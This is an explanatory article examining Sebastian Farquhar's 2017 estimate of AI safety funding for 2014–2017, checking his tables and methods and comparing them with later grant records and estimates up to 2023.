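# Sebastian Farquhar's 2017 estimate of AI safety funding

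## What the 2017 estimate found

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* is a short article in which Sebastian Farquhar estimated how much money went into AI safety in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and forecast the amount for 2017. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an Oxford charity, published it on 1 February 2017. Farquhar estimated the total at $1.75 million for 2014 and $6.56 million for 2016. He expected about $9 million for 2017, though he also gave a higher figure for that year.

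In these figures, "AI safety" covers only work by organisations that explicitly try to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the risk that AI far more capable than people destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The count excludes computer scientists who worked on verifying software for other reasons, even if their work might later prove useful, and people working on near-term AI policy.

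Farquhar had joined CEA to set up its Global Priorities Project, and *Seb Farquhar*, an undated staff profile, describes him as by then a project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Both employers appear in his figures, which was hard to avoid in such a small field. The field's size also explains the interest in the numbers, since one large grant could change the proportions of the whole field. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, included a heading in its own report on AI risk about who else was working on the problem. Farquhar thought that people in the field already decided where to invest partly on an impression of its make-up, and he wanted to give them firmer figures. He conceded that research output or headcount might matter more than money, but money was easier to measure.

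### The organisations in the count

In 2014, two organisations accounted for nearly all the spending. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that worked on mathematical questions about keeping a superintelligent system's aims in line with human interests. Its researchers paid little attention to deep learning, the neural-network approach behind most recent progress in AI. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at Oxford University led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had introduced the subject to many readers. FHI worked mainly on strategy, asking what society as a whole should do about advanced AI and in what order.

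The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is relevant here mostly because it distributed other funders' money. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute general support* describes it as a research and outreach organisation working on global catastrophic risks. According to Open Philanthropy, Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation to FLI after its January 2015 conference. Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* then named 37 research teams that were to share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy. Passing donations through a second funder is called regranting, and it can lead to double counting because both funders may report the same dollars. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a strategy centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run together. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe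 and beneficial* (2015) announced the same award as a £1 million grant. Farquhar listed the centre once, under FHI.

FLI chose its grantees in 2015, but Farquhar assumed that the research teams spent nothing until 2016. He counted funding on a spending basis, in the year when people did the work it paid for. An award basis would instead count a grant's whole value in the year it was awarded or committed, even if the grant lasted several years. On that basis, 2015 would have been by far the largest of the three years, and funding would have appeared to collapse in 2016.

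The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, is hard to classify. It spent $920,000 in 2015 on training that was only partly for AI researchers, and FLI gave it $111,757 specifically to train those researchers. An organisation like this needs apportionment, which means counting only the share of its budget that goes to AI safety. General support grants, such as the $100,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for FLI, make apportionment harder. They go to an organisation as a whole rather than to a named project, so the grant record doesn't show how much was for AI safety.

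The remaining three groups are industry teams: Google DeepMind in London, OpenAI (a non-profit at the time, though Farquhar put it under industry) and Google Brain, Google's other AI research group. Farquhar put DeepMind's safety team at between three and four full-time equivalents at the end of 2016, and OpenAI and Google Brain at 0.5 to 1.5. One full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time for a year, or the same amount split among several people. By comparison, MIRI, the largest group, had seven research fellows. Most of DeepMind's safety researchers had arrived right at the end of the year, so a December headcount gives only a run rate, which is what a full year at that staffing level would cost. Actual spending in 2016 would have been lower.

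### The table

Farquhar sorted spending by field of work and, for technical research, by type of institution, but not by funder. The figures below are in millions of dollars, as he published them.

| Field | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, academic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical, industry | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical, non-profit | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
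| **Technical total** | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 | 5.66 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Training in rationality | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | to be decided |
| **Grand total** | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

The total grew by 87% in 2015 and by 100% in 2016, and the forecast implied a further 39% in 2017. In 2015, MIRI and the new industry teams each added $0.70 million, and everything else combined added $0.13 million. The biggest addition in 2016 was academic technical research, which went from nothing to $1.22 million, mostly funded by FLI. Industry added another $0.90 million that year.

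Estimated spending doubled in 2016, but Farquhar acknowledged that this overstated the growth in effort. Several researchers had left MIRI and FHI for DeepMind and OpenAI, where salaries were much higher. He estimated that a lightly funded non-profit researcher who moved to OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much in the table, without adding anyone to the field. He added in a footnote that the same researcher might conceivably be ten times more valuable at DeepMind.

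### Had non-technical work fallen behind?

Farquhar concluded that funding for non-technical work had not kept up with the growth of the field. Readers can check this against his own figures. The second line below is the total for strategy, ethics, outreach and rationality.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, $ millions | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 | 5.66 |
| Non-technical, $ millions | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.90 | 3.40 |
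| Non-technical share of total | 46% | 28% | 29% | 37% |

The claim that non-technical spending lagged behind technical spending holds for the two years to 2016. Technical spending multiplied by 4.9 and non-technical spending by 2.4. The whole lag dates from 2015, when technical spending grew by 147% and non-technical spending by 16%. In 2016 they grew at almost the same pace, technical spending by 98% and non-technical spending by 104%. Farquhar expected non-technical spending to grow by 79% in 2017 and technical spending by only 21%, so his forecast implied that the gap was already closing when he wrote.

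The 2014 starting point of 46% is also a poor guide to what the balance ought to be, because it rests on only two organisations. It is FHI's budget divided by the combined budget of FHI and MIRI, and Farquhar noted that FHI did a little technical work as well.

The figures support his claim better if it refers to strategy alone. Strategy fell from 46% of the total in 2014 to 28% and then 23%, and was forecast to be about 24%. The broader non-technical share stayed level in 2016 because of small ethics, outreach and rationality projects that had not existed, or had not been counted, before.

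### Where the published figures disagree

The article has several internal inconsistencies. They do not affect the totals for 2014 to 2016, but they matter to anyone quoting the 2017 forecast or the smaller rows.

The smallest discrepancy is in the 2017 column, where the rows add up to $9.06 million but the stated total is $9.09 million. The missing $0.03 million is almost certainly CFAR's. Farquhar assumed that FLI's grantees would spend 31% of their grants in 2017, and 31% of CFAR's $111,757 grant is about $0.03 million. He seems to have included this sum in the grand total while marking the rationality row as undecided.

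The total above the 2017 pie chart is different, at $10.5 million. Farquhar explained that he had assumed, for the pie charts only, that CFAR would spend $1 million. Adding that to the other rows gives $10.06 million, so about $0.44 million of the difference has no explanation in any version of the article. The 2016 total includes only CFAR's FLI grant of $0.04 million, while the 2017 chart includes its whole guessed budget, so the two totals don't measure the same thing. Using the chart's total would raise the growth from 2016's $6.56 million from 39% to 60%, and a good part of the extra growth would come from this change in what is counted. Stephen McAleese's later survey, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, quotes the forecast as about $9 million, which is the table's figure and the better one to use.

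Farquhar also wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but the table shows them rising from 0.93 to 1.50, an increase of 61%. He may have used the previous year's growth, which was 16%, or carried the number over from an earlier draft. The table is safer to rely on because its strategy row agrees with the budgets of the individual projects. The error matters for his argument because technical research grew by 98%, and strategy looks much more neglected beside it if it grew by 20% rather than 61%.

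The ethics and outreach rows appear to be swapped in the published table. In Farquhar's project-by-project figures, the ethics projects for 2017 total $1.10 million, which is the table's number for outreach. They consist of two university projects at $0.5 million each, at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Carnegie Mellon University, and two smaller grants. The outreach projects total $0.16 million, the table's number for ethics. The 2016 entries show the same reversal, to within rounding. The swap does not affect the totals, but it makes outreach appear to grow more than sixfold in 2017, when Farquhar expected it to stay about level.

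### What Farquhar recommended

That correction makes it easier to understand why one of his recommendations was for more outreach, which would have been odd if outreach spending had been about to pass $1 million that year. He thought there was little outreach because organisations feared framing the subject badly, and he cautiously suggested that it might be worthwhile for someone to fill the gap over the next year or two.

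Farquhar wanted more variety in technical research. MIRI's agenda was still the largest coherent project, and he called for more lead researchers to take up other agendas, especially the one in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on practical safety problems in modern machine learning. He also urged the field to help new academic centres recruit, naming Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and a centre that the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio was planning. His figures give this advice some support. The $1.22 million of academic technical spending in 2016 was spread over about twenty projects, nearly all at $0.1 million or less, so no university group's spending was close to MIRI's $1.75 million budget.

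Farquhar proposed a training route for strategy and policy, perhaps a PhD or master's course at an existing university. He reasoned that people could see how to become technical safety researchers but not how to become strategists. Without more strategists, he expected gaps in communication between safety teams and with the rest of the AI field, and in guidance for policymakers. He may well have been right, but spending figures cannot confirm it, because a shortage of willing donors would produce the same low spending as a shortage of trained people.

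Farquhar also warned donors that the academic grants supporting FHI and FLI's grantees would end in 2018, which could create a "funding cliff", although FLI had just announced a second round. He advised against holding money back for that year if it meant missing an urgent opportunity.

The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview article from later in 2017, repeated the main recommendations without mentioning the inconsistencies.

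### Versions of the article, and the missing list

Three copies of the article are in circulation. CEA's original, published on 1 February, has the table only as an image. The copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, is the fullest and carries a revision note dated 7 February. It has the table as text, a link to the underlying data, and an added caution that the recommendations were tentative and that a little new information could change them significantly. The third copy, AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), came out on 20 February but lacks these additions.

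Only the Forum copy includes a note thanking FLI for funding the research project behind the article, so readers of the other two copies were not told about the connection. *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) describes what was probably the same project, funded by a $119,670 FLI grant to CEA for work on what the AI safety community should fund. If so, the study was an entry in its own table, at $0.04 million for 2016. The table also includes AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) had announced its FLI grant of $49,310. FLI therefore paid for a count in which its own grants account for much of the growth in 2016. There is no sign that this biased the numbers, and FLI's grants are among the easiest entries to check because it published the awards.

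A reader on the Forum asked Farquhar to list the 50 organisations he had included. The stored copy of the page shows no direct reply, but Farquhar posted a one-line comment on the article pointing to all the data, most likely in response. The data have 45 lines but only a little over thirty distinct names, because some organisations appear more than once, including Stanford on four lines and MIRI on three. Farquhar's "more than 50 organisations" may include groups that had a programme but no budget he could estimate, though he did not publish the names of any such groups.

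## How the estimate was made, step by step

Farquhar published the 45 lines of data behind his estimate, along with his main assumptions, so anyone can repeat most of the count in a spreadsheet. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on eight decisions that required judgement, from what to include to how to guess at 2017. For a few of them, a different but reasonable choice would have changed a year's total by $1 million or more.

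### Setting the scope

Farquhar counted a project if the people running it, or others in the field, described it as AI safety. He left out research on transparency (making a system's workings intelligible to people) done for other reasons, along with the software verification and near-term policy work already mentioned. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* says the technical work was excluded because it would have been hard to judge how much of mainstream computer science was relevant and to find its budgets. Counting everything that might help make advanced AI safe, regardless of who did it or why, would have given a larger total, though nobody knows how much larger. That total would also have depended heavily on the counter's opinion of what was relevant.

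The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) makes it possible to partly measure the effect of leaving out near-term policy work. It lists all 37 of the institute's awards with their amounts, and Farquhar's data omit three: a study of legal liability for autonomous systems, a project on autonomous weapons and a meeting on AI and jobs. Together they came to $322,892. On the schedule he used for other FLI grants, they would have added about $0.12 million to 2016, less than 2% of that year's total. The technical work he left out probably received far more funding, but there is no similar list of it.

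The rule was hard to apply evenly. The count includes a Carnegie Mellon project on verifying AI-controlled physical systems because FLI funded it under a safety programme, but it would exclude a similar project funded by an ordinary research grant. Farquhar left out the meeting on AI and jobs but counted a Stanford study of the transition to an AI economy. The total may also include some of the ordinary computer science he meant to exclude. When Open Philanthropy reviewed FLI's grants after a year and a half, it had become more worried about proposals that nominally addressed safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway.

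### Listing the projects

Of the 45 lines, 34 are FLI grants. The other eleven are the main budgets of MIRI and FHI, three industry teams, three new university programmes, a small Yale group on the politics of AI, and two lines for FLI's own outreach and conferences. Coverage is therefore very good where a funder had published a list, but elsewhere it depends on whom Farquhar knew and asked. Writing to every organisation for its budget would have been more thorough but much slower.

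Omissions from Farquhar's data make his total too low, and one way to find them is to compare his list with someone else's. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that shared staff with Open Philanthropy, published an overview in 2015, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, that named five organisations working on the problem. Two of them, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, are missing from Farquhar's data. GiveWell had no budget figure for either because both were new, so Farquhar may have known about them but been unable to estimate their budgets.

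### Apportioning mixed budgets

Where an organisation worked only partly on AI safety, Farquhar estimated the relevant share from the mix of its projects, but he didn't publish the shares. For some organisations he seems to have counted only a grant meant for AI work. CFAR's 2016 figure is $0.04 million, which is 37% of its FLI grant. If he had counted CFAR's whole budget at the 2015 level of $0.92 million, the 2016 total would have been $7.44 million, or 13% higher. Counting only the earmarked grant avoids that overstatement but misses any general donations that an organisation spends on AI.

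The 2014 total is the easiest to test, since it consists of two organisations and outsiders had reported budgets for both.

| | Farquhar, 2014 | GiveWell, August 2015 | Open Philanthropy, February 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $0.95 million | $1.24 million (2014 revenue) | about $1.1 million |
| FHI | $0.80 million | about $1 million (2013 budget) | about $1.1 million |

GiveWell summarised both budgets as about $1 million a year. The last column comes from Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014). Farquhar's combined figure of $1.75 million is $0.25 million to $0.5 million lower than the total of either pair of figures.

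Counting only part of the budget as AI safety spending could easily explain the gap for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Open Philanthropy's figure included all the overhead that Oxford charged, as well as conferences and other programmes, and FHI did not work only on AI. Its *Annual Review 2016* lists biotechnology safety among its core research areas. If the full budget was $1.1 million, Farquhar counted 73% of it, which is plausible.

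The same explanation doesn't fit MIRI well, because nearly all its work was about AI. More likely, the figures differ because they measure different things. GiveWell gave MIRI's revenue, and a charity can take in $1.24 million, spend $0.95 million and save the rest. Open Philanthropy's figure appears to come from MIRI's 2012 tax return. The 2014 estimate passes this check, but the check is rough because neither outside source gives 2014 spending for either organisation.

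### Dating the money

Farquhar had no spending records for individual FLI grantees, so he applied one schedule based on aggregate data. On a $100,000 grant it works like this:

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending basis (Farquhar's schedule) | $0 | $37,000 | $31,000 | $32,000 |
| Award basis | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The schedule also allows a check of the academic row of Farquhar's table. The 20 grants he put in this category total $3.16 million on FLI's list. He also counted $0.05 million in 2016 for Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which did not come through FLI. Adding that to 37% of the grant total gives his 2016 figure of $1.22 million for academic technical spending. For 2017, 31% of the grant total plus $0.50 million for the Berkeley center gives his figure of $1.48 million.

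Counting the 34 Future of Life Institute (FLI) grants in full in the year they were awarded, with every other budget unchanged, would raise the 2015 total from $3.28 million to about $9.5 million and cut the 2016 total from $6.56 million to about $4.2 million. The award total is slightly uncertain. The listed amounts add up to $6.70 million, the annual report gives $7.1 million, and FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page gives $6.5 million for the same 37 grants.

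The two bases differed less in practice than they appear to. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that FLI had to pay out Elon Musk's contribution at $2 million a year for three years. FLI therefore issued most multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants. Dating each of those one-year grants separately would give a result closer to Farquhar's than to the award basis in the table.

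The weakest part of the schedule is the zero for 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid out roughly $2.6 million in research grants that year, mostly as first instalments. This is 36% to 40% of the awards, depending on the total used, so Farquhar's 37% for 2016 may be the first instalment moved a year later. He said he had delayed the figures slightly because money takes months to get through university bureaucracies, but FLI expected most projects to start by September 2015. If the grantees had started then and spent evenly over three years, the total would be about $3.8 million for 2015 and $6.4 million for 2016, and growth in 2016 would drop from 100% to 67%.

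The problem is clearer in individual lines. Grace expected the FLI grant for AI Impacts to last one year, until September 2016, yet the schedule puts 63% of it in 2017 or later. Farquhar also seems to have applied the schedule to FLI's own costs. FLI spent about $87,000 on outreach and $145,000 on conferences in 2015, and 37% of those sums gives the $0.03 million and $0.05 million in his 2016 column. Since FLI had already spent that money, his 2015 total should have been about $0.23 million higher, and his 2016 figures for FLI's own work have no real basis.

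### Pricing industry researchers

Farquhar had no company budgets to work from, so he estimated how much time researchers spent on safety based on conversations with some of them and with people outside industry. He then multiplied that time by $300,000 per researcher, including overheads and computing. Dividing his figures by that rate gives the staffing he assumed.

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 forecast |
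|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | $0.40m (1.3 FTEs) | $1.00m (3.3 FTEs) | $1.50m (5.0 FTEs) |
| OpenAI | $0.15m (0.5 FTEs) | $0.45m (1.5 FTEs) | $0.45m (1.5 FTEs) |
| Google Brain | $0.15m (0.5 FTEs) | $0.15m (0.5 FTEs) | $0.15m (0.5 FTEs) |
| **Total** | $0.70m (2.3 FTEs) | $1.60m (5.3 FTEs) | $2.10m (7.0 FTEs) |

The 2016 total looks much more like a run rate than a year's spending, because its 5.3 FTEs match Farquhar's headcounts for the end of the year. He counted three to four people at DeepMind, 1.5 at OpenAI and 0.5 at Google Brain, or five to six in total. His notes describe DeepMind's team as one researcher and three new hires. If the new hires each worked one month of 2016, DeepMind's safety work that year came to 1.25 FTEs and cost about $0.4 million, not $1.0 million. That would lower the total for the whole field to about $5.9 million.

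The cost per researcher affects the total even more. At $600,000 each, industry spending in 2016 would be $3.2 million, raising the field's total from $6.56 million to about $8.2 million and industry's share from 24% to 39%. Combining this higher cost with part-year staffing at DeepMind gives a total of $6.9 million. That is close to Farquhar's published figure, but only because one change raises the total and the other lowers it. Payroll figures from the companies would reveal either error. Leaving industry out would have given a firmer total of $4.96 million, but it would have been obviously incomplete.

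Because the estimate uses a single price of $300,000 per researcher for industry and actual budgets for everyone else, a lightly funded non-profit researcher who joined OpenAI would cost ten times as much in the table. For the increase to be tenfold, the researcher must have cost only $30,000 a year before, which is an extreme case. MIRI's 2016 budget comes to $250,000 for each of its seven research fellows, not far below the industry rate. But that budget also pays for other staff and running costs, which remain when a researcher leaves, so MIRI's spending would fall by much less than $250,000.

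The table also shows low costs for academic work. Open Philanthropy was surprised that many FLI projects had budgets of around $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. At Farquhar's rate, one industry researcher adds as much to the estimate as five of these projects. FLI had limited overheads to 15% of a grant and told finalists that proposals below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, so universities may have covered part of the real cost.

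If Farquhar was right that the same researcher may be worth much more at a company, spending may reflect the value of the work better than a headcount would. He could be right, since a company's safety researchers work near the people who build the systems. But testing the idea would require a measure of what the researchers produced, which budgets don't provide.

### Removing regranted money

Someone adding up announcements could have counted the money for the Oxford strategy centre, which Farquhar called SAIRC, three times, first in the donations to FLI, then in FLI's award to the centre, and again in the budget of FHI, which housed it. Open Philanthropy put $1,186,000 into FLI's programme, so counting that contribution more than once would alone have inflated the total noticeably.

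Farquhar avoided this by counting money only at the final recipient, where people did the work. He gave SAIRC its own line and labelled FHI's main budget as excluding it. He also made an exception to his dating rule, entering $0.13 million for SAIRC in 2015 and $0.50 million in each of the next two years, which is consistent with a three-year grant spread evenly from the autumn of 2015. With SAIRC included, FHI's budget rises 29%, from $0.93 million in 2015 to $1.20 million in 2016. This is consistent with FHI's report that it grew by a third in 2016, although that figure probably refers to staff.

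He may have missed a smaller case of double counting at MIRI. His data include $1.75 million for MIRI's 2016 budget and, on a separate line, $0.09 million from its FLI grant. An organisation's budget normally includes spending funded by grants, so he probably counted that $0.09 million twice. MIRI's accounts would show whether he did.

### Sorting by field

Farquhar assigned FLI's grants to fields by reading their abstracts, and other projects by looking at their websites. He counted each project entirely under one field. Splitting projects between fields would have required more guesses about what share belonged to each. Assigning a project to the wrong field doesn't change the grand total, and such mistakes matter most in rows with small totals.

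Farquhar put two $200,000 grants in different categories, though both seem to be for technical projects about ethics. One went to a Duke University team that proposed using game theory and machine learning to build moral considerations into an AI system, and he put it under ethics. The other went to a University of Washington team that proposed algorithms to let planning software respect ethical limits, and he put it under technical research. With the swapped rows corrected, the Duke grant made up more than two fifths of all ethics spending in 2016.

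FHI's budget matters more for the larger categories. Farquhar put all of it under strategy, though FHI counted technical AI safety among its core areas. Counting a fifth of its $1.20 million as technical work would lower strategy's share of the field in 2016 from 23% to 19%. He also noted that FHI and MIRI did a good deal of outreach, none of which appears in the outreach row. FLI still publishes the project summaries, so a second person could test the sorting by labelling the same abstracts without seeing his labels.

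### Forecasting 2017

To estimate the 2017 figure, Farquhar combined the 31% instalment of FLI's grants with guesses about how fast other organisations would grow. He called the result a very loose guess and had not checked it with the new centres. Counting only money that organisations had already committed to spend that year would have been more cautious.

Most of the forecast growth comes from three university programmes: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the new programme at Carnegie Mellon. Farquhar forecast $0.5 million for each, up from almost nothing, and together they account for $1.40 million of the $2.53 million increase. FHI's main budget adds $0.60 million and DeepMind another $0.50 million, although no company had publicly committed to expanding its team. The winding down of FLI's existing grants offsets a little of this growth.

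Farquhar warned that slow hiring at the centres would limit spending. If the three programmes had spent no more than in 2016, the forecast would have been about $7.7 million, and growth would have been 17% instead of 39%. But he left out Bengio's planned centre and FLI's second round of grants, either of which could have made up some of the difference.

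## What grant records showed for 2017 to 2023

Nobody seems to have repeated Farquhar's count after 2017 ended, so there is no single figure to compare with the $9.09 million forecast in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. The most complete evidence is Open Philanthropy's grant database, which covers only that funder's grants. Open Philanthropy's awards rose so much in 2017 that the forecast looks far too low, but most of the rise came from one grant to OpenAI, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that money was for AI safety.

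### Open Philanthropy's awards

A list of 323 events in the history of AI safety, posted on the discussion site LessWrong in 2026, includes Open Philanthropy's yearly awards for technical safety. In each of the first three years, a single grant seems to have dominated the total.

| Year | Technical-safety awards | Largest grant | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.19 million | FLI's research programme, $1.19 million | nearly all |
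| 2016 | $6.56 million | Center for Human-Compatible AI, $5.6 million | 85% |
| 2017 | $43.2 million | OpenAI, $30 million | 69% |

According to the compilation, the OpenAI grant made up most of the 2017 total. The grants for the two earlier years are likely matches, judging by their size and date.

The 2016 total equals Farquhar's figure for that year by coincidence. His figure covers spending by the whole field, while the 2016 total here is what a single funder awarded for technical work. The two overlap very little, since Farquhar counted only $0.05 million for the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016.

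### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy made the OpenAI grant in March 2017, a month after Farquhar's article came out, so his forecast could not have allowed for it. Good Ventures, the foundation that paid the money, dated all $30 million to that month in *OpenAI — General Support*, which counts the grant on the award basis. But Open Philanthropy (2017) described the grant as $10 million a year for three years. Spreading it over those years reduces the 2017 total by $20 million, to $23.2 million.

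The first $10 million alone was more than Farquhar had forecast for the whole field, and 22 times the $0.45 million he had estimated for OpenAI. At his rate of $300,000 per researcher, it would have paid for 33 people rather than the 1.5 he had assumed.

The grant can reasonably be called safety spending. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment, making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Open Philanthropy thought that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing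 risk. It also expected the partnership to make safety research more respectable at other institutions.

On the other hand, the grant to OpenAI was for general support, and most of it probably paid for work other than safety. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI. It also wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership as well as the work the money would fund. Anyone who thinks faster AI progress increases the danger might see part of the grant as harmful, and Karnofsky later acknowledged that some people believed OpenAI had been bad for the world overall. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

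Open Philanthropy planned an in-depth review at the end of the three years, which might have shown what the grant had changed. An Effective Altruism Forum member later searched for a published review and found none.

Even people who accept the grant as safety spending may disagree about what kind it was. The compilation lists it under technical safety. But Open Philanthropy, the funder, later guessed in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that 35% to 90% of it had supported AI governance, meaning the policies, norms and institutions that shape AI's effects on society. That would leave $3 million to $19.5 million for everything else, including technical safety.

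The choice makes a large difference to the 2017 total. Each line below replaces Farquhar's figure for OpenAI and leaves the rest of his forecast unchanged.

| What to count for OpenAI in 2017 | OpenAI, $ millions | Whole field, $ millions |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's estimate of its safety staff | 0.45 | 9.09 |
| 35% of the first year's money, the lowest governance share | 3.50 | 12.14 |
| All of the first year's money | 10.00 | 18.64 |
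| The whole grant, on an award basis | 30.00 | 38.64 |

The approach in the first line is right for a count like Farquhar's, though 1.5 people may have been too few by the end of the year. A general grant adds to safety spending only when the recipient puts more people or computing power into safety. Including the grant would make more sense in a study of donors' priorities, because Open Philanthropy clearly meant it to reduce risks from AI.

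### What organisations spent in 2017

A December 2017 review of AI safety charities gives actual spending for a few organisations, of which MIRI is the best test of Farquhar's forecasts. MIRI spent roughly $1.9 million that year, and Farquhar's forecast of $2.08 million was within 10% of that. About $0.08 million of his forecast was probably the FLI grant he seems to have counted twice.

MIRI is another case where a year's awards were a poor guide to that year's spending. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* lists a grant of $3.75 million over three years, awarded in October 2017. That is nearly twice what MIRI spent that year. *Timeline of AI safety* reports that people who had become rich through cryptocurrency also gave to MIRI in 2017. MIRI planned to grow, with a spending target of $3.5 million for 2019.

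The forecast was less accurate for smaller organisations, but the sums were too small to matter much. AI Impacts had a budget of about $60,000, while Farquhar had counted about $15,000 for it, based on his schedule for its FLI grant. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which he left out, had an annual budget of about $750,000 and seems to have spent a little less than half of it on AI. Correcting both errors would add about $0.4 million to the forecast.

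FHI asked the reviewer not to include it. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) lists an award of $1,995,425 in March 2017, slightly more than the $1.80 million Farquhar had forecast for FHI and its strategy centre together. But the award doesn't show how much FHI spent that year. There seem to be no comparable spending figures for the company teams or the new university programmes, which accounted for most of the growth Farquhar expected.

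The forecast was fairly accurate for MIRI, the one large part that can be checked, but MIRI made up less than a quarter of the total. It was also one of the easier parts to predict, because it was an established charity with a known budget. If the rest of the forecast was equally accurate, spending in 2017 was about $9 million by Farquhar's definition. Spending would still have been a poor guide to how much money was entering the field.

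### Estimates for 2019 and 2020

In early 2020, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, estimated the resources of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. His *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* put the movement's funding for work on potential risks from AI at $40 million in 2019, about 10% of its total. He warned that the figures were extremely rough and that he had not checked them with the people involved.

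Todd started with Open Philanthropy's database and averaged its grants in each area over 2017 to 2019, with minor adjustments. He used an average because the grants were large and irregular and often lasted three years or more. He then guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year for work on the long-term future and on building up the movement. He divided that sum among several causes according to his impressions, assigning only part of it to AI.

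Grant totals varied irregularly from year to year. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 grants, fitted a straight line to the inflation-adjusted annual totals for 2015 to 2021. The totals rose by an average of $9.34 million a year, but the line explained only 42% of the variation between years. With just seven annual totals, a trend that strong would appear by chance about 11% of the time if there were no real growth.

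The OpenAI grant came to $10 million a year, and Todd didn't say whether his adjustments removed it from his $40 million average. Leaving it out would reduce his estimate to $30 million if he had counted it, and adding it would raise the estimate to $50 million if he had not.

A three-year average happens to match the payment schedule of the OpenAI grant. It works less well for the $55 million that Open Philanthropy awarded in 2019 to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. That grant was to last five years, or $11 million a year, but averaging it over 2017 to 2019 gives $18.3 million a year and covers two years before the award. If Todd counted both grants in full, they made up $28.3 million of his $40 million.

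Todd also left out company budgets and donors who did not give explicitly as part of effective altruism. Company teams had made up nearly a quarter of Farquhar's total for 2016. The same article gives a larger figure of $83 million for AI, which includes a notional $100,000 a year for the labour of each of about 430 people. This counts some money twice, because grants already paid some of those people's salaries.

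In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated that between $10 million and $50 million went to reducing AI risk in 2020. Todd's figure falls inside this range, but that is weak support because the top is five times the bottom. The low end is 10% above Farquhar's 2017 forecast, and the high end is 450% above it. Still, a wide range was probably a fairer way to present the evidence than a single figure, given how much Todd's estimate depended on how he treated two grants.

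### McAleese's count up to 2023

Stephen McAleese's survey of AI safety funding, first published in 2023, used a definition close to Farquhar's. It covered research on reducing risks from advanced AI, including existential risks, and left out near-term subjects such as privacy, fairness and jobs.

McAleese listed several earlier estimates, starting with about $9 million for 2017. He presented this as an estimate of that year's spending, but it was a forecast Farquhar made in February. Todd's $40 million for 2019 is more than four times as large, but the two figures don't reliably show growth because Farquhar forecast spending, while Todd's figure is mostly an average of awards.

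To get his own total, McAleese first added up the AI safety grants in the main funders' databases. The 2022 figures below are from the original survey, and the 2023 figures are from a January 2025 update.

| Funder | 2022, $ millions | 2023, $ millions |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 73 | 46 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 7 | 30 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 5 | 4.3 |
| FTX Future Fund | 32 | closed |
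| **Sum** | 117 | 80 |

The Long-Term Future Fund mostly makes small grants to individuals and projects, and about 40% of its money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. To avoid counting this money twice, McAleese left Open Philanthropy's gifts to the fund out of Open Philanthropy's total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, had also given significant sums to the Long-Term Future Fund. McAleese did not mention deducting those gifts, so his totals may count a little money twice.

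The yearly totals count each grant in full in the year it was awarded, which explains some of the changes between years. McAleese gave the example of an $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021, which was to last five years. All of it counts toward the 2021 total, though spending it evenly would have come to $2.2 million a year.

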